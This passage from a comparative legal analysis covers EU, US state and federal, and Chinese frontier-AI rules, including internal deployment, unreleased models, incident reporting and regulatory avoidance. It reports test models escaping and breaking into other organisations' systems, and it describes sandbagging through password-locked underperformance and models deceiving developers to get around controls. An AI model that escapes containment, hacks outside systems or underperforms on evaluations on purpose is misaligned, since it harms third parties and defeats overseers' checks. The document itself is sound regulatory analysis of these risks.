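Yew and colleagues say the research exclusion in Article 2(6) could be abused because it does not clearly rule out commercial research. A company could label product work as research, keep the results to itself, and ignore it when data or models from that research end up in products. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academic researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act. The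 exclusion can therefore suit a company that keeps its research secret better than a university group that shares it.

### Models that a company uses only itself

Internal deployment means a developer uses a model inside its own company, before or without public release. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company may use such a model for legal work or hiring, but safety researchers worry most about its use in AI research, where it helps design and train its successors. If that greatly speeds up progress, the most capable models could be ones that no outsider has examined. OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded.

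The duties in Chapter V of the AI Act apply to a general-purpose model only once its provider places it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market.

An AI system is a model together with whatever lets people use it and lets it act, such as an interface, tools and access permissions. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to a system when its provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", but for a model the article mentions only placing it on the market. The Act could therefore cover a company's internal coding agent but not the model inside it.

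Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal systems under the Act:

1. The developer puts the system into service. Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use, including "for own use in the Union". Giving staff in a European office access to an internal system fits those words, and nothing in the Act's definition of an AI system depends on whether the users are employees or customers.
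2. The developer places the system on the market. This requires supplying it for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", and the supply can be free. Another EU regulation, from 2023, defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business.
3. The developer is a "deployer" in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and the Act applies to deployers located in the EU wherever the system comes from. The European staff of an American company could meet that description.
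4. People in the Union use the system's output. A developer might run a research agent in the United States and send its results to engineers in Europe, who then work with them.

Pistillo himself doubts some of these. Few people would say that a company places a product "on the market" by letting its own employees use it, and reading the phrase that broadly would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Act also does not explain what "in the Union" and "on the Union market" mean for software that runs on servers outside the Union.

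#### From the system to the model

All four readings concern systems, but risk assessment, security and incident reporting are duties that apply to models. Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model until it has an interface and tools, so nearly every model in serious internal use would qualify. He adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models and ignore those built on the most capable ones.

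He also acknowledges that a narrower scope for models might be deliberate, since lawyers have described the duties on model providers as a light version of the duties on systems.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give his interpretation some support, because their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". But under a sentence in recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

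How many models this sentence exempts depends on what "essential" means. A model that summarises a developer's staff meetings is clearly outside the Act. A model that writes most of the code for the company's commercial chatbot looks essential to a service, and a model that screens job applicants affects people's rights. The hard case is a model that does research for a product the company may sell in two years. The sentence that brings internal models into the Act and the one that exempts some of them are both in a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

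#### Is AI research "scientific research"?

A developer could also argue that Article 2(6) excludes a model that automates AI research because the model exists for "scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow, because it covers only a model that its developer built and uses solely for research, and a general-purpose model rarely has a single purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is no longer excluded once the resulting system goes into service.

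The Act defines neither kind of research, so he borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which exempts scientific research from some of its duties. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, while product research aims to develop a product or improve its manufacture. In AI, small-scale scientific research might mean training a model with a deliberate flaw to study whether safety training removes it, or examining the inside of a small model to see how it computes its answers. Making chips run more efficiently for the next training run would be product research.

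He admits that the comparison has weaknesses. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider. The GDPR's broad concept of scientific research includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also a poor guide when a learning method that someone discovered out of curiosity becomes the basis of the company's next model. A developer that claimed the exclusion for its main research agent would still have to explain why the agent's work ends up in the products it sells.

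#### What follows for a developer

Pistillo's interpretation can be applied to an American developer that has a Paris office and a powerful model it has not released.

| Situation | Would the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Staff in Paris use the model every day through a coding agent | Yes, to the agent and, through recital 97, to the model |
| Only staff in California use it, but they send its results to Paris | Arguably to the agent, less clearly to the model |
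| Only staff in California use it, and nothing it produces reaches Europe | No |
| Staff in Paris use a small model built solely to study how neural networks work | No, because of Article 2(6) |
| Engineers are still training the model and nobody uses it yet | No, because of Article 2(8) |

In the second row, the output brings the agent under the Act. Under recital 97, however, the model counts as placed on the market only if its provider puts the system into service, which arguably happened in California. In the third row, no reading brings the case under the Act, because every reading requires some connection with the EU. Even under the interpretation most favourable to the regulator, a foreign developer can therefore keep its best model out of scope by keeping the model and its output outside the EU.

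The last row is also less certain than it looks. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short summary of the memorandum, places experiments, pre-training and later training outside the Act. But in the memorandum itself, Pistillo leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all of these stages or only some.

If a developer later releases a model in Europe, the duty to manage systemic risk also covers the model's development. Signatories of the Code commit to continue developing and using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. So only models that never reach the EU market fall entirely outside the rules, and a developer may not decide until late whether to release a model there.

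### Models still in testing

Until the summer of 2026, this question mostly concerned specialists. Then AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and the AI Office began to investigate. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its test environment.

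Several lawyers and analysts think the EU AI Act does not cover unreleased models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 commentary from the German think tank cep, relies on two provisions. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, and Article 55(1)(c) requires serious incident reports only from providers whose models are on the market. If an unreleased model breaks out during an internal evaluation, its developer therefore has no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, look into crashes on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

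Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reaches a similar result from the definitions of "general-purpose model", "provider" and "placing on the market", which together mean that every duty in Chapter V starts at release. It is more cautious about this conclusion, however, and treats the scope of the duties as open to interpretation. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers say the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

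Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. Arab48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has defended the law by saying that its rules cover a model's life cycle. Her point is sound for a model that its developer eventually sells in Europe, but it does not explain how the rules would apply to one that stays in the laboratory.

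The dispute is partly about law and partly about facts that outsiders do not have. One such fact is whether a model was already on sale. The law firm Faegre Drinker's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), names two models in the OpenAI case, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one described as unreleased. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI cannot rely on Article 2(8) for Sol, because the exclusion protects only work before release. Outsiders also do not know whether employees in Europe were already using the unreleased model for ordinary work. If they were, the case for treating it as internally deployed, and therefore covered by the EU rules, is much stronger.

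The exception for real-world testing probably does not apply to these models, even though they left the laboratory. Under the Act, a company plans real-world testing and carries it out with the authorities' approval, and nobody planned for these models to reach the open internet.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that a deeper cause is the drafters' assumption that a model can be meaningfully bounded when someone deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. This assumption fits poorly with agents, AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. An agent with access to tools can do damage during a test, before the provider's duties begin.

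The gap has at least two possible remedies. Küsters wants the Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents from testing, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. That would be quick, but guidance cannot create a duty that the Act excludes. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether to update the Act, and that critics doubted whether the AI Office's powers were strong enough. An amendment would settle the matter more firmly, but it would reopen a law that the EU amended only in July.

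On internal use, the leading American developers face a clearer rule at home than in Europe. California needed little drafting to cover it: Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. Applying that rule doesn't require anyone to interpret the word "market" or establish whether people in the EU have access to the model. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law also names the development of a model as one of its triggers, although in both states the main disclosure duties still begin with deployment.

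### Avoiding the rules through definitions

All these boundaries give companies a reason to place themselves just outside them. Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", a word for behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count, a manoeuvre must comply with the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save the company money or trouble. They sort the possibilities into three tiers according to how much of the Act a company escapes:

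- Scope: the company arranges its technology or business so that the Act does not apply at all.
- Exemptions: the company accepts that the Act applies in general, but fits its work into an exemption such as the one for research or open-source models.
- Categories: the company accepts that it has duties, but gets its model or itself into a category with lighter ones.

Their example of "benchmark shopping" belongs to the last tier. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, it can consider benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A developer close to the threshold could publish only the benchmarks on which its model does badly. It could also train the model to underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted GPT-4 and Claude so that a password in the prompt controlled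 how well the models scored. They compare this to Volkswagen's software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

Selective publication might well be legal. Sandbagging is harder to defend as legal avoidance, because the Commission can fine a provider that gives it misleading information, and a model that hides capabilities behind a password would probably count as misleading. The developer could also be caught if the AI Office ran its own evaluation or an employee used the whistleblower tool.

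Yew and colleagues acknowledge finding little evidence of companies doing such things under the Act, which was still new when they wrote, so they argue largely from precedents in other fields. The motive they describe may also be weaker at the frontier. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. The first figure is trivial for a company that can train a model above the threshold. Such a company has more to gain from avoiding a delayed release, or from not having to disclose its most advanced work to the regulator.

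## What US rules require: voluntary federal review, state laws and pending bills

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, and the federal government relies on tests and promises that companies can decline. California, New York and Illinois, however, have passed binding laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and some of the duties in those laws are stricter than the AI Act's. American rules are usually called looser than the EU's because there is no federal law, but that description fits the federal government better than it fits these three states.

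### Federal tests that developers can decline

The main federal document on testing is an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government networks and infrastructure, and its section on frontier models deals with a single danger, their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

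1. The government develops classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

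Under the order's wording, the 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so the government may see the model well before the public does. Many summaries instead describe it as a window before public release.

No step of the federal review is compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had likened the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves US medicines, but the final order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about competitiveness, then cut the review window from 90 days to 30.

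The EU doesn't license models either. A provider notifies the Commission and can release its model without waiting for approval. The two systems differ most when a company refuses to cooperate. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on the model and fine the company, whereas the order gives the NSA access only to models that developers choose to submit.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the arrangement voluntary in form but stresses how much administrative structure it creates. A developer that wants federal contracts may find it hard to decline an invitation from the NSA, but that pressure is informal and would be weak for a developer with no government business.

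The US and the EU also decide differently which models to cover. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmarks with the EU's published criteria. Anyone who knows how much computing power a company used for a model can tell whether it is above the EU's threshold. The American tests measure ability directly, so they could catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. Their secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold, but it prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether officials apply that threshold evenly.

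The government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. Officials discussed the June framework with companies in August but did not make it public, so outsiders do not know what participating companies have agreed to do.

### The White House accord

President Trump added a broader set of promises on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The one-page accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the first layer as controls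 that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and fixes problems, an outside firm audits the company, and the company's board of directors reviews the results.

On paper, the accord covers some of the same ground as the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It also applies during training, whereas lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the training of models that never reach the market. But the accord is only one page long and does not define what counts as a sufficient control or what an auditor should look for. It leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings.

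After a meeting in early December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also agreed to announce by then how they will monitor whether their models gain access to other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

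A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty. CBS News reported that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published material that would let the new federal AI task force enforce the pledge, and noted that Trump had ruled out federal regulation.

The task force could still lead to firmer requirements. Its report is due 120 days after it began work, around the beginning of February. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The AI Act already imposes a similar duty on providers in its upper tier.

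### Binding rules in three states

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, is the model for the other two state laws. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

California's law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for its upper tier. The ten thousand chips that would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days would need nearly four months to reach 10^26. A model between the two thresholds is subject to the EU's heaviest duties but to none in California.

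Most of California's duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing can therefore train such a model and avoid those duties. The EU has no revenue test, so its rules would apply to the same laboratory as soon as it put the model on the European market.

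California's law also covers fewer harms than the EU's rules. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the EU's Code covers, only if they lead to such an incident. It does not address copyright or training data, and it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, much as the AI Act excludes military use.

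#### Publication and internal use

Within this narrower field, California requires more public disclosure than the EU does. A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company defines dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why.

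Under the EU's Code, companies give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, and confidentiality rules protect most of what they file. The AI Office therefore sees more than California's regulator does, while researchers, journalists and rival companies can learn more from the documents California requires.

The rule on internal use, which extends to unreleased models, is also stricter than the EU's. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

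#### Incidents and penalties

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The 15-day limit matches the longest initial deadline under the EU's Code, but the definition of an incident is much narrower than the EU's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. In Europe, a provider whose model is on the market would have to report the theft even if no one was hurt.

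A large developer that breaks California's law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The California statute gives state officials no power to test a model, order a particular safeguard or take a product off the market. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but they face no fine under the statute if they fail to do so, because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

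One unusual strength of the law is that a large developer violates it by failing to comply with its own framework, even if the state never required the promise it broke. If a company wrote its commitments under the White House accord into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce them, which no federal official can do at present. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

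The law also forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a monthly update.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk identically. A developer can therefore use largely the same documents in both states.

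New York goes further on enforcement. Safety incidents must be reported within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write rules and, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, will share enforcement with the attorney general. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers must file disclosure statements and pay towards the office's costs, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The maximum fine is still much smaller than the EU's, but New York will have a specialist regulator, as the EU does.

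Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first American law to require a yearly independent audit. The audit checks the developer's compliance, and neither California nor New York requires one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't require one either. The disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California, a company must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as a large frontier developer, MeriTalk reports.

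A compliance audit can establish that a company did what it promised, but a company with lax promises can pass. All three states regulate mainly by disclosure, and according to the preamble to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care".

#### A national standard by default

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer frontier models in all of them. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40%. A company would gain little by keeping a separate framework for Texas when it has already published one online for California. Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect relies on the same mechanism, which here operates within one country.

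The state laws also make the EU's influence harder to identify, because an American developer that publishes a safety framework or tightens its control of internal models may be responding to California law. The EU's influence is clearer in copyright policies, which the three state laws do not require.

### The federal campaign against state laws

The Trump administration would prefer the states to stop. An executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different sets of rules. An executive order binds federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's law by itself, so this one puts pressure on the states indirectly:

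- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional interference with trade between states.
- The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws. States that have them lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
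- The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

This last form of override is called preemption, in which a US federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The order cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad law and does not mention SB 53. But it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that may violate the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, by forcing companies to disclose information, and the frontier laws consist largely of disclosure requirements. The order also calls on Congress to preempt state laws, with exemptions for some subjects, such as child safety, but not for frontier safety.

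So far the campaign has not stopped states from passing frontier laws. New York finished the RAISE Act three months after the order, and the Illinois bill passed 110 to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, MeriTalk reports. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI, but that lawsuit challenges Colorado's discrimination law, not a frontier law.

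Only Congress can settle the matter with a general federal rule. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the administration's proposal, which had not become law when the archive copied it in July. California's lawmakers prepared for preemption by writing SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law overrides it, and so that the state can accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of the ones it requires.

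### What Congress might pass

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would write CAISI into law, and licensed private organisations would audit frontier developers. It would also preempt certain state laws, a preemption Pillsbury described as temporary.

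Obernolte then drew up a narrower and tougher bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July. It uses California's 10^26 threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, and sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
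- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, must also publish a framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO), which reports at least every six months.

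Besides checking compliance, the IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill is stricter than the EU's Code about who decides, because the Code lets the developer set the criterion. But the bill's criterion is hard to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. It could also allow a large risk if the model were useful enough. The IVO would be judging its own client, and it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

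Under the bill, a theft of model weights or any loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. This would close the biggest gap in California's definition. Officials could raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold in either direction.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but it has no clear power over a model that a developer uses only in California.

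Ordinary breaches would cost up to $1 million each, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately. A breach lasting a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, the same order of magnitude as the EU's maximum fine for a company with a $20 billion turnover.

#### The price of a federal law

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The California, New York and Illinois laws consist mainly of such obligations. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue under the federal law.

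The word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws survive, although a ban on enforcing laws suggests otherwise. The July text sets no end date or delayed start for preemption, but it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If courts read section 9 as covering existing laws, developers could spend much of that year subject to neither the state duties nor the federal ones.

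The November midterm elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, making the federal rules a minimum. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The AI Act has no rule aimed at that work and covers it only under disputed readings of its provisions on internal use.

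The bill may still not pass. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so this one must start again in January. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

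### Where "looser" is right

The table compares the EU's upper tier with what American law requires now and what the July bill would add.

| | EU upper tier | State laws | Federal measures now | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models on the EU market, normally above 10^25 operations | In California, developers of models above 10^26; most duties need revenue above $500m | Companies that volunteer | Developers of models above 10^26, in three tiers |
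| What they disclose | Mostly confidential files to the AI Office, plus a public training summary; first incident report in 2–15 days under the Code | Public frameworks and risk summaries; incidents in 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Nothing compulsory | Public frameworks and audit reports; incidents in 72 hours |
| Who checks | The AI Office, which can test models itself | State officials; private auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The NSA and CAISI by agreement; auditors that companies hire | The Commerce Department, auditors and licensed IVOs |
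| What a breach costs | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Up to $1m per violation in California; up to $3m for repeats in New York | No legal penalty | Up to $1m a day; suspension of dangerous models |

In summer 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. These break-ins are a useful test case for both regimes. Europe's reporting duty covers a wide range of serious incidents, but lawyers dispute whether it applies to an unreleased model. California's law clearly applies to an unreleased model above its threshold, but a break-in that injured nobody might not count as an incident. The developer would probably have to report such a break-in only if the model had deceived the company to get around the company's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed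 to provoke such deception. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours if the developer had lost control of the model.

US rules are most clearly looser than the EU's in what officials can do once they find a danger. If a developer released a model after its own tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the Commission could order it off the European market. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if the release broke the company's framework. To stop the release itself, the federal government would have to rely on powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the export controls used in June 2026.

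## What Chinese rules require and how Chinese models reach Europe

Chinese law on generative AI is older than the AI Act and stricter in one respect, because companies must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Neither Europe nor the United States requires this. The review is mostly about content and covers only services for people in China. It largely does not apply to models that Chinese companies publish for foreigners to download, which include many of the strongest models that Europeans can run on their own servers.

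### Content rules for public services

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. Some duties would be familiar in Europe, such as respecting intellectual property and preventing discrimination.

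Under Article 17 of China's generative AI measures, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator. In practice this covers any general chatbot, and the filing works much like a licence because officials can delay it. Regulators can also require a provider to explain the sources, size and type of its training data. Only officials receive that explanation, whereas the EU's AI Act requires a public summary.

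A February 2024 document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, describes the assessment's tests. Each company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them about political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The document also contains an instruction for companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps someone make biological or chemical weapons, but no test or pass mark for these dangers.

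Two later texts did little to change this. The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden metadata that identifies the provider. They resemble the AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes more than its rules for frontier models. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI, under which the state will support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no specific duty.

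None of the three texts requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Article 2 of the 2023 measures is much clearer than the AI Act about internal use. It excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the measures don't cover a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research or releases only abroad.

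### Promises, standards and a change of tone

Voluntary documents cover dangerous capabilities more fully. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. They promised to run safety teams, test models adversarially before release, protect their infrastructure and support research on frontier risks. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had already signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, under which companies define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. No regulator enforces either set of commitments.

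The closest Chinese counterpart to the EU Code's list of systemic risks is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance, with no filing deadlines or fines for companies that ignore it.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards are not yet binding, and they would matter most if they covered training and internal use, which the 2023 measures leave out.

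That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that party theorists now take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence that China will adopt a rule on it.

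China is also building its own international institutions. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If that body develops safety standards, Chinese companies could cite those when Europeans ask them to follow the EU's.

### New controls on models that leave China

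The most important recent change concerns exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter analysis, explains that the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

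- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

California uses the same computing threshold, and no Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2×10^25 operations, which puts them in the EU's upper tier but outside California's law. Four Chinese models had crossed the parameter threshold, although a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.

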